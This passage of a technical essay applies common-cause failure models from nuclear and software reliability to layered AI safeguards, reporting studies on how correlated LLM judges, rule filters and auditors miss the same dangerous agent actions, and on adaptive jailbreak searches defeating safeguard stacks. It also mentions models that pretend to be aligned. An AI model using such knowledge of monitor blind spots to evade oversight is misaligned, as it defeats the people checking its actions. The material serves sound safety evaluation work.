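### Input difficulty as a shared parent

Eckhardt and Lee's result can be drawn as a small Bayesian network, with one node for the difficulty of the input and an arrow from it to each version. For the middle row of the earlier table, the probabilities are:

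| Input | Probability | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The network has no arrow between the versions because they are conditionally independent given the input. If version A fails, the input must have been hard, so the probability that B fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1. For Littlewood and Miller's extension, the input node needs four states (hard for both methods, for A only, for B only, or for neither), and each version has its own conditional probability table.

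As with the botched overhaul, classes that are too coarse give the wrong answer. If one in ten "hard" inputs makes every version fail and the rest make none fail, both tables stay the same, but the true probability of joint failure is 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴.

A specification mistake needs its own node, as the contaminated hydraulic fluid did in the valve example. If the specification is wrong for one input in 10,000, and every version fails on those inputs, the probability that three versions all fail rises from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

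The same structure describes hardware if the parent is the operating environment. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) builds on a 1987 hardware model by Hughes, in which a stressful environment makes every pump more likely to fail. Unlike a pump, which may fail today and work tomorrow in the same conditions, a program that fails on an input fails on it every time. The 0.1 in the software table therefore reflects uncertainty about which program the team will write.

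Littlewood also points out that these tables are easier to estimate for hardware than for software. Hardware engineers can observe many similar components in a modest number of environments, whereas software engineers have two or three versions and an enormous number of inputs.

### Idaho National Laboratory's scores for software

Nuclear plants are replacing analogue controls with digital ones, so their risk analysts need a figure for shared software failures. One option is a bounding assessment, which assumes that the software fails and calculates the consequences. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, argue that this method understates the safety gained from digital controls and can lead plants to pay for diversity that hardly reduces the risk.

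A team from Idaho National Laboratory and two universities proposes a way to estimate β instead. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, combine two existing techniques. The first, by Kančev and Čepin, lets one component belong to several common-cause groups, each with its own β. If Q is a component's total failure probability, group w fails together with probability β_wQ, and the component fails alone with probability

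(1 − Σβ_w)Q.

The second is a scoring scheme much like the Unified Partial Method, with new weights for software and a divisor of 100,000. A complete lack of diversity and identical inputs each score 23,976 points.

Shorthill and colleagues apply the method to a reactor trip system with four divisions. Each division has its own sensors and two processors that compare the readings with the trip limits. All eight processors run the same software, so they form one group, and the two in each division form another because they also share inputs. For the software of one processor, the results are:

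| Failure | β | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors together | 0.429 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both processors in the division | 0.568 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| This processor alone | – | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ |

With a β of 1 for the whole group, all eight would fail with probability 1.87 × 10⁻⁴. The method reduces this by a factor of 2.3 because the divisions have separate sensors. This is sound, since different readings may not all trigger the same fault, but the size of the reduction depends on a single score, the rating for input similarity. No other rating differs between the two groups, so it accounts for the whole gap between 0.429 and 0.568.

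The two values of β add up to 0.997, just below the limit of 1. If both groups had scored one grade worse for operator interaction, the sum would have exceeded 1, and the analyst would have had to rescale the values.

The results for another set of processors, which vote on the trip signals, are harder to accept. They all run the same software and receive the same inputs, yet their β is also 0.568, which implies that 43% of their software failures affect one processor and leave the others working. With the best scores for everything else, β would fall to 0.48. The scheme lowers β for good testing and analysis, but these measures should mainly make faults rarer, because any fault that remains is in every copy of the software.

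Shorthill and colleagues developed the method because data on software failures were lacking. Instead of deriving the weights from such data, they chose them to emphasise diversity and human interaction and to let β range from 0.001 to 0.999. The total failure probability of 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ comes from another of the laboratory's models. Shorthill and colleagues note that shared failures outweigh individual ones in the results, as they had assumed for a system with little diversity. This agreement does not test the method, because they had set the weights with such systems in mind.

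Other published values of β differ widely. According to Tyrväinen, a 2003 study of a Korean reactor design used 0.03 for software. Shorthill and colleagues took their hardware failure probabilities from the same study. EPRI recommends values from 0.001 to 0.1 for similar functions that run on similar platforms but respond to different plant conditions. Tyrväinen also describes a Nordic method that bases β on the number of shared inputs and the complexity of the software, but nobody had validated it by 2021.

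*Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (Tyrväinen and Björkman, 2024) later applied the modified beta-factor method to an imaginary boiling water reactor from an international benchmark. The method made the calculations much simpler than the alpha-factor model, which becomes unwieldy for groups of more than eight components. The scored β values mostly gave slightly lower common-cause probabilities than the alpha factors did, depending on the assumptions. Because the benchmark's failure data are fictitious, the comparison can show how closely the models agree with each other but not whether either matches real software.

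## Do layered AI safeguards fail independently?

Safeguards built from language models don't fail independently. Models that check the same thing miss many of the same cases, even when different companies made them. A rule filter and a language model come much closer to failing independently, but nobody has shown that they fully do. None of the measurements below includes a human reviewer.

### The multiplication argument

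An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and use other software, so one bad action can delete a company's database or publish a password. Developers therefore often check each proposed action before it runs. A typical stack of safeguards has some or all of these layers:

- a rule filter, which blocks text that matches fixed patterns;
- a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless;
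- an AI judge, which is a general-purpose language model that reads the action and returns a verdict;
- a human reviewer, who decides the cases that the other layers pass on.

A dangerous action gets through only if every layer misses it, so the layers form a 1ooN group, like the shutdown valves. Each extra layer also adds a chance of blocking a harmless action by mistake.

People usually justify stacking safeguards by multiplying their miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule filter that missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and an AI judge that missed 10.5%. If the two failed independently, 1.4% of dangerous actions would get past both, and adding a second independent judge with the same miss rate as the first would cut that to 0.15%.

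Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, both start from the equation that replaces this multiplication when failures are correlated:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two safeguards see the same inputs and miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The equation follows from treating each safeguard's result as a variable that is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The probability that both miss is the average of the product of these variables, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1−p)).

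| ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes joint misses about twice as common as they would be if the safeguards failed independently. If each misses 1%, the same correlation makes joint misses about eleven times as common. Shared causes also mattered more for the valves when the channels were more reliable.

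Two safeguards can't both miss a case more often than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% and the other 5%, the joint rate is at most 5%, and ρ cannot exceed about 0.69. A modest correlation between a weak safeguard and a strong one may therefore be close to the maximum. The equation covers only two layers, and, as with a third valve, correlations between pairs don't determine how often three layers fail together.

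### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang collected 1,119 actions, each labelled allow, warn or block, and counted misses on the 560 that a safeguard should block. The rule filter had 174 patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They saw each action without its human-written description, which often revealed the threat.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Observed | Effective layers |
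|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 cases, or 10.5%. Their misses overlapped on 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if they were independent, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. The rule filter's misses overlapped with Opus's on 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if they were independent.

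The last column converts each result into an effective number of layers,

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. One layer like Haiku or Opus lets through 10.5% and two independent ones let through 1.1%. The observed 5.2% is what about 1.3 such layers would let through, so the second judge was worth about a third of a layer.

Even if two layers' misses overlap completely, n is 1 only when their miss rates are equal, and higher otherwise. Yang also tried a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the cases. Pairing it with a judge would give an n of at least 1.83, even if the blocklist missed everything the judge missed. Yang therefore reports this minimum alongside every result. The minimum is between 1.0 and 1.15 for most pairs in the table, but reaches 1.3 to 1.4 for those with GPT-5.5.

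Using a second judge from another company helped little. Yang ran a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with each of the other four judges was equivalent to having between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

A safeguard's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the filter's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Nearly all the newly caught cases were ones all four judges had already caught. Choosing a further layer depends on knowing which of the current stack's misses it catches, and testing that layer alone can't show this.

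### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The judges and the filter could also answer "review", which passes the action to a person. The table above counts this as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. Counting these answers as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and its joint misses with Haiku from 6 to 31.

Yang calculated every result twice, once counting escalations as catches and once as misses. The choice reversed five conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when escalations counted as catches. For example, it appeared to catch 21 cases that all three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were escalations. The main contrast remains when escalations count as misses. Pairs of judges are then equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, all four judges together to 1.65, and the filter with one judge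 to between 1.86 and 2.09.

Whether to count an escalation as a catch or a miss depends on the human reviewer, and Yang had no data on one. Counting every escalation as a catch assumes a reviewer who is always available and never wrong, while counting every one as a miss assumes there is no reviewer. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer fails independently of the machine. This is plausible and suggests showing reviewers the action before the verdict, but Ghanem doesn't measure the effect.

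### Why independence was not established

The filter and each judge missed between two and ten of the same cases, and such small counts can hide a real association. Yang planned a formal test using the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses a case the filter missed, divided by the odds that it misses a case the filter caught. A ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, a pair's 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2.

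None of the four pairs passed the test for independence. For the filter and GPT-5.5, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10. Three of the four intervals were so wide that the pair would have failed even with an odds ratio of exactly 1. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required only that ρ be within 0.3 of zero. Yang rejected that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, although their odds ratio of 8.5 shows that they were clearly not independent.

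The filter's miss rate also varied widely around its 13.4% average. It missed about 6% of cases in two of the three collections, but these were easier tests because one had been used to tune the rules and the developers had added rules after finding gaps with the other. The third collection covered areas the default rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts, software supply chains and network traffic, and the filter missed 46 of its 87 cases (52.9%). Even if its misses were independent of the judge's, a filter with that miss rate would let through about half of what the judge missed.

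Pooling the collections may also make the filter look more independent than it is. In the pooled data, its odds ratios with the four judges range from 0.7 to 2.2. When Yang compared cases only with others from the same collection, the ratios rose to between 1.7 and 4.0. None of these four is statistically significant, but all are above 1, which suggests that the filter and the judges tend to miss the same cases.

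A further check used dangerous shell commands that another team collected. Every layer missed most of them. The filter's misses and the judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, while misses by pairs of judges were much closer to complete overlap.

None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the filter's patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so the filter's near-independence on these collections of actions is weak evidence that it would stay nearly independent under a deliberate attack.

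### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test against attacks that adapt to the safeguards, in this case automated searches for prompts that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. They used two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The study is more useful for showing how easily a measurement of joint failure can mislead.

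They put seven safeguards around each model: two filters that inspect the prompt, a guard classifier, two probes that read the model's internal activity, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that tries several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. They then separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker who targets each safeguard separately get the same requests past both? | The harmful request, though the wording may differ |
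| Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? | The exact prompt |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Nothing, since the attacker targets the whole stack |

Only the second asks for the ρ in the equation above.

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard with the same 100 harmful requests. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, the correlation between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. They also repeated the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard, and successes in pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the scatter of the estimates. The safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, but the experiment gives no evidence that shared weaknesses in the safeguards are the cause.

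Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easy to get an answer to and others were hard, whatever safeguard was in place. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes this effect in software. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2 it fell only 34%. The share also varied for the AI judges, where difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang scored difficulty.

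The guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, but it let through only 3% of attacks, so there were too few misses for this to be evidence of diversity. It let through 19% of a second kind of attack, so a deployer who had seen only the results for the first kind would have trusted it too much.

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. One pair had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither safeguard blocked any prompts and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. Two valves jammed open would also be perfectly correlated, even if they had jammed for unrelated reasons. Comparing each safeguard's results with those of the unprotected model reveals this problem.

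The third question matters most to someone who runs the stack. Without the guard, the six remaining safeguards each let through between 65% and 75% of attacks on Vicuna. The results were:

| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that got past all six separately | 47% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

The count in the second row already allows for correlation, but it was still too optimistic. The safeguards run in sequence, and some change the next one's input, so testing them separately misses how they interact. Separate tests also underestimated how often the combined safeguards would refuse harmless prompts. The full stack of seven refused 83% of these prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. The unprotected model refused 8%.

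### Errors shared across language models

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the overlap between Yang's judges is part of a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

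Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

These percentages can't serve as ρ because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A judge that can only answer "safe" or "dangerous" has only one possible wrong answer in each case, so any two such judges would agree 100% of the time by this measure.

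*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of 130 models became more alike as the models became more accurate, including between models from different developers. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they share no weakness.

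Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model 41%. All nine judges still showed the bias after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Two judges can miss fewer cases together even as their mistakes become more correlated. Suppose each judge's miss rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the correlation between their misses, ρ, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of cases both miss falls from 3.7% to 1.2%. The stack is safer, but the second judge now catches only about 40% of what the first misses, down from 63%.

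Gorbett and colleagues reached a related result with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, then counted how often two models both treated a false claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe they rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. A deployer may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate second judge than by choosing one from a different model family.

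All these measurements require knowing the right answers, which is rarely possible once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. Among the models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It cannot detect the rest, where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

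### Shared failure conditions in alignment training

The safeguards discussed so far check a finished model's inputs, outputs or actions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself safe, fail independently. Their argument is conceptual and contains no measurements. They note that if ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ when the failures are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated.

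Dung and Mai then judge seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- the model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned;
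- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- the model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

The last condition affects six of the seven techniques, all except "Scientist AI", a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a reason not to use it. They still call it promising in theory, because so few of the seven conditions affect it. They also see an opportunity in combining debate, where two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations. These two techniques have mostly different weaknesses, but nobody knows whether they would work together.

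Some of Dung and Mai's judgements are shaky. For example, they mark one technique, iterated amplification, as safe from deceptive models in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to them. They call the analysis exploratory, which seems right.

In Bayesian network terms, they have drawn arrows from seven shared causes to seven techniques but left the probability tables empty. Two techniques that share five causes might still rarely fail together if each cause is unlikely or seldom defeats them, while two that share only one might nearly always fail together. The diagram is a reasonable guide to which combinations deserve research, but it doesn't show how much safer a second technique makes a model.

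## How much credit can redundant AI safeguards be given?

On current evidence, a second language model that checks the same actions as the first justifies a redundancy credit of about 2 at best. A rule filter justifies a credit of about 8, as long as nobody writes actions to get past it. Both figures come from Yang's counts of which safeguards missed which of 560 dangerous actions, and they may not hold for other systems.

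### A β for two AI judges

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the actions and shared 29 of those misses, so using both judges cut the misses by a factor of 2.0. If their misses had been independent, the factor would have been 9.5.

To turn these counts into a β, suppose, as Fleming did for hardware, that a shared cause always defeats both judges and that all other misses are independent. If the judges miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both miss with probability J, the probability of a shared miss is

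γ = (J − p₁p₂) / (1 − p₁ − p₂ + J).

For Haiku and Opus, the estimated rate of joint misses from shared causes is 4.8%, which corresponds to 27 of the 29 joint misses, with the other two attributed to coincidence. Dividing 4.8% by each judge's miss rate of 10.5% gives a β of 0.46. Annex D allows at most 0.10 for a field device, and the Norwegian study suggested 0.12 for shutdown valves.

| Layer added to Opus | Misses left, out of 59 | Credit | Credit if independent | Implied β |
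|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 29 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.46 |
| Sonnet | 49 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.81 |
| Rule filter | 7 | 8.4 | 7.5 | None detected |

When the judges have different miss rates, β here means the fraction of the better judge's misses that the other judge also misses. Haiku and Opus are the most favourable pair of the six. For the other five, β is between 0.55 and 0.81, and adding the second judge cuts the better judge's misses by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6.

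The rule filter's credit of 8.4 is based on only seven joint misses. The 95% confidence interval for that count extends to about 14, which would reduce the credit to about 4.

A β calculated this way mixes failures from shared causes with failures on hard inputs, because both add to the joint count in the same way. If two valves have the wrong seals, both fail whatever the plant demands of them. Two judges may miss the same action simply because it is hard to recognise, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes.

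The distinction affects how much a developer could gain by making the judges less alike. When escalations to a human count as catches, Yang attributes between 32% and 54% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty. If the same range held for Haiku and Opus, and a developer removed every other source of overlap, 13 to 19 actions would still get past both. The credit would rise to between 3 and 4.5, well short of 9.5. These figures may be optimistic, because Yang warns that the remaining overlap need not come from a shared cause.

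Difficulty also makes β depend on the test cases. If Yang had added another 560 actions, on which the two judges had the same miss rates but failed independently, the combined β would have dropped from 0.46 to about 0.24 with no change to either judge.

### Auditors that share a model or tools

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI auditors that check the work of an AI agent. The auditor and the agent may share a model family, training data, tools, guardrails or hosting. Each shared component c has a probability γ_c of making both miss a fault. If the components act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

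γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γ_c), multiplied over the shared components.

If q is the probability of missing the fault for any other reason, each reviewer's total miss probability is p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and β is γ/p. For example, if a shared model contributes 3% and shared tools 1%, γ is just under 4%. If p is 10%, β is 0.40. Using a different model for the auditor would remove the 3%, but using a different company's copy of the same tools might not reduce the 1% at all.

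If k reviewers share these components, counting the agent itself as one, a fault escapes them all with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Like the common-cause term for a group of valves, γ is a floor that no number of similar auditors can lower.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate γ using Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about two independent votes. On the main set of questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

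Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of 0.44 from two effective votes out of nine. With an assumed miss rate of 10%, this gives a γ of 4.6% and a β of 0.46, the same as for Haiku and Opus. The exact match is partly luck, because β would be 0.49 with the measured correlation and the roughly 32% error rate of Kohli's models. The similarity is still useful evidence, because two very different tasks both give a β near one half.

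Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on Kohli's main set, much less than the share Yang found. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which may not predict well what models find hard, whereas Yang used the misses of other safeguards.

### Is there a floor?

Data on pairs cannot establish that the floor exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. They compare their model with one in which faults vary in difficulty but no fault defeats every reviewer with certainty. Both models match the same 10% miss rate and the same correlation:

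| Reviewers | Escapes if independent | Shared-component model | Difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The data are therefore compatible with any floor from zero to 4.6%. At least three reviewers are needed to distinguish the models, and even three may not be enough, because a model with a 1% floor gives 3.33%, which is hard to distinguish from the 3.20% with no floor.

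In Yang's counts for three judges, Sonnet missed 26 of the 29 actions that got past Haiku and Opus. When fitted to the Haiku and Opus counts, the shared-component model predicts that a third, equally capable judge would miss 27, and the difficulty model predicts 19. The 26 misses are consistent with a floor that adding similar judges would not lower, but they could also reflect Sonnet being the weakest of the three, since either model would predict more misses from a weaker judge. GPT-5.5 then blocked 13 of the 26 outright, so many actions that get past three Claude models can be caught by a different model.

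### Which audit results rest on declared values

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an auditor would catch a fault that the agent had missed. They call the inputs "declared" because they chose them instead of measuring them:

| What the auditor shares with the agent | β | Basis | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools, guardrails and hosting | 0.90 | Declared | 9.9% |
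| Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | 0.70 | Declared | 29.0% |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | Kohli's panel | 50.9% |
| No AI component | 0.05 | Declared, from the top of IEC 61508's range for logic | 85.9% |

The main example is an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same AI model family. The team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, which is the 9.9% it finds multiplied by an assumed 60% chance that it reports what it finds. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the operator can rewrite the logs, the team detects no tampering with them, whatever the value of β, because the model assumes that altered logs leave nothing to examine.

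The ranking is more robust than the percentages. In the model, an internal team with a different AI and tamper-proof records does about six times better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. Part of that advantage comes from the assumed β of 0.05, and no one has measured β for real audits.

A rule-based checker shares no AI component with the agent, but it can share a data path. If both read records through a connector that cuts off long files, both miss whatever was cut. Two protection layers that measure pressure through one blocked tapping fail in the same way. The checker's author and the person who configured the agent may also have made the same specification mistake.

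### Three models and a vote

A Bayesian network can represent the data path and the voting rule as well as the models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts a beta-factor split inside such a network. It studies a pipeline that looks up the hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images.

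The researchers replaced the third agent with three models that vote on each statement. Each model read saved pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors, and assumed that 80% of future substances would have more than one hazard statement.

| Configuration | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Overall failure probability |
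|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting did far better than the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. This cannot happen in a stack where any single layer can block an action.

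The network calculates the probability of system failure as

v + (1 − v)Φ,

where v is the probability that the voter itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. A shared cause, which defeats all three models, accounts for a chosen fraction of the best model's failures. This definition avoids the impossible results that a geometric mean can give for unequal channels.

Raising that fraction from 0 to 1 increases the upper limit for the vote only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because GPT-5-mini rarely fails and so few of its failures can be shared. The vote mostly fails when Gemini and Qwen are both wrong, and the split has no parameter for a weakness that only those two share. On substances with several statements, Gemini and Qwen would fail together on about 4% of demands if their failures were independent, but on 10% if every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure.

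The voter matters more. If it fails on 5% of demands, the system's failure probability rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and voting loses most of its advantage over Gemini alone. The one observed failure involved the voting rule. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, but one of them left out a statement. The Bayesian network did not include this fallback.

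Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini performs better. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, so the repeated runs added little independent evidence. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated interval for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. The substances were also not a random sample, and the models may have seen the substances' classifications in training. Because every model read the same saved page, the test does not cover the case where an earlier agent fetches the wrong page and all three models fail together.

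### Assumptions that came with the method

A plant's β relies on assumptions that AI safeguards often break, such as a stable failure rate. A valve degrades between proof tests, so λDUτ/2 is meaningful for it, but an AI judge doesn't wear out and a proof test doesn't restore it. Its miss rate depends on the cases and how they are presented. Yang collected verdicts twice from what the records list as the same version of Opus, with different instructions and batches. It missed 48 dangerous actions the first time and 72 the second. A version of Sonnet wrongly flagged six of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in the other.

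Model versions can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout the main collection, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the field recording which model had responded showed the change. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so the switch could have been mistaken for a difference between the collections. A valve supplier who swapped products this way would invalidate the plant's reliability data.

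Past equipment is also a weaker guide for AI safeguards, because a newer model can perform worse than an older one. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, whereas Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection that fixed the versions. Yang attributes most of the difference to the version.

The most serious difference is that an attacker can choose the demands, whereas pressure surges are not aimed at the conditions in which both valves stick. If a rule filter and a judge together miss 1.25% of dangerous actions, as the filter and Opus did, an attacker who can make 100 unrelated attempts has a 72% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who has found an action that works can repeat it, and the second layer then deserves no credit. Under adaptive attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed's layer-by-layer estimates were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive.

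Shared causes are also harder to list for AI safeguards. A plant engineer can look up who maintains each valve, but model developers seldom disclose enough about training for a customer to know what two models have in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat undisclosed components as shared, which seems the right default. They also want auditors to record the configuration that is actually running, and cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and gave no warning.

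The overlap between judges varied less between collections than their miss rates did. In Yang's collection with fixed versions, each pair of judges was equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers when escalations counted as misses, compared with 1.22 to 1.44 in the main collection. A β for judges may therefore transfer better than the miss rate it multiplies.

### A high β, a causal network or no credit

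The argument for a conservative β is that it is simple and gives up little credit. With a β of 0.8, near the top of the range for Yang's pairs, the credit for a second judge is at most 1.25. An assessor could cap the credit for a rule filter at 4, the lower end of what Yang's counts support, much as IEC 61511 caps the credit for an ordinary control system at 10.

This is conservative only about redundancy. Yang's judges missed between 60% and 73% of the dangerous shell commands that another team collected. If an assessor expects a miss rate of 10% and the true rate is 60%, no choice of β will make the result safe.

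A causal network can represent factors that β leaves out, such as a shared connector, a version change or a voter's fallback. Suppose the rule filter and Opus read actions through a connector that garbles 1% of them so badly that neither layer can recognise the danger. Their joint miss rate rises from 1.25% to 2.2%, and the filter's credit drops from 8.4 to about 5. An engineer can see from the network that repairing the connector would help more than adding another judge.

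But the network needs probabilities that nobody has measured, and counts of joint misses cannot show whether safeguards failed together because the case was difficult or because they share components. The network also omits any cause the analyst didn't think of, as happened with the voting fallback. Even when a shared cause is found, it may not be removed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which uses Bayesian networks for hazard scenarios, notes that different sensor principles often reduce shared influences but do not entirely eliminate them.

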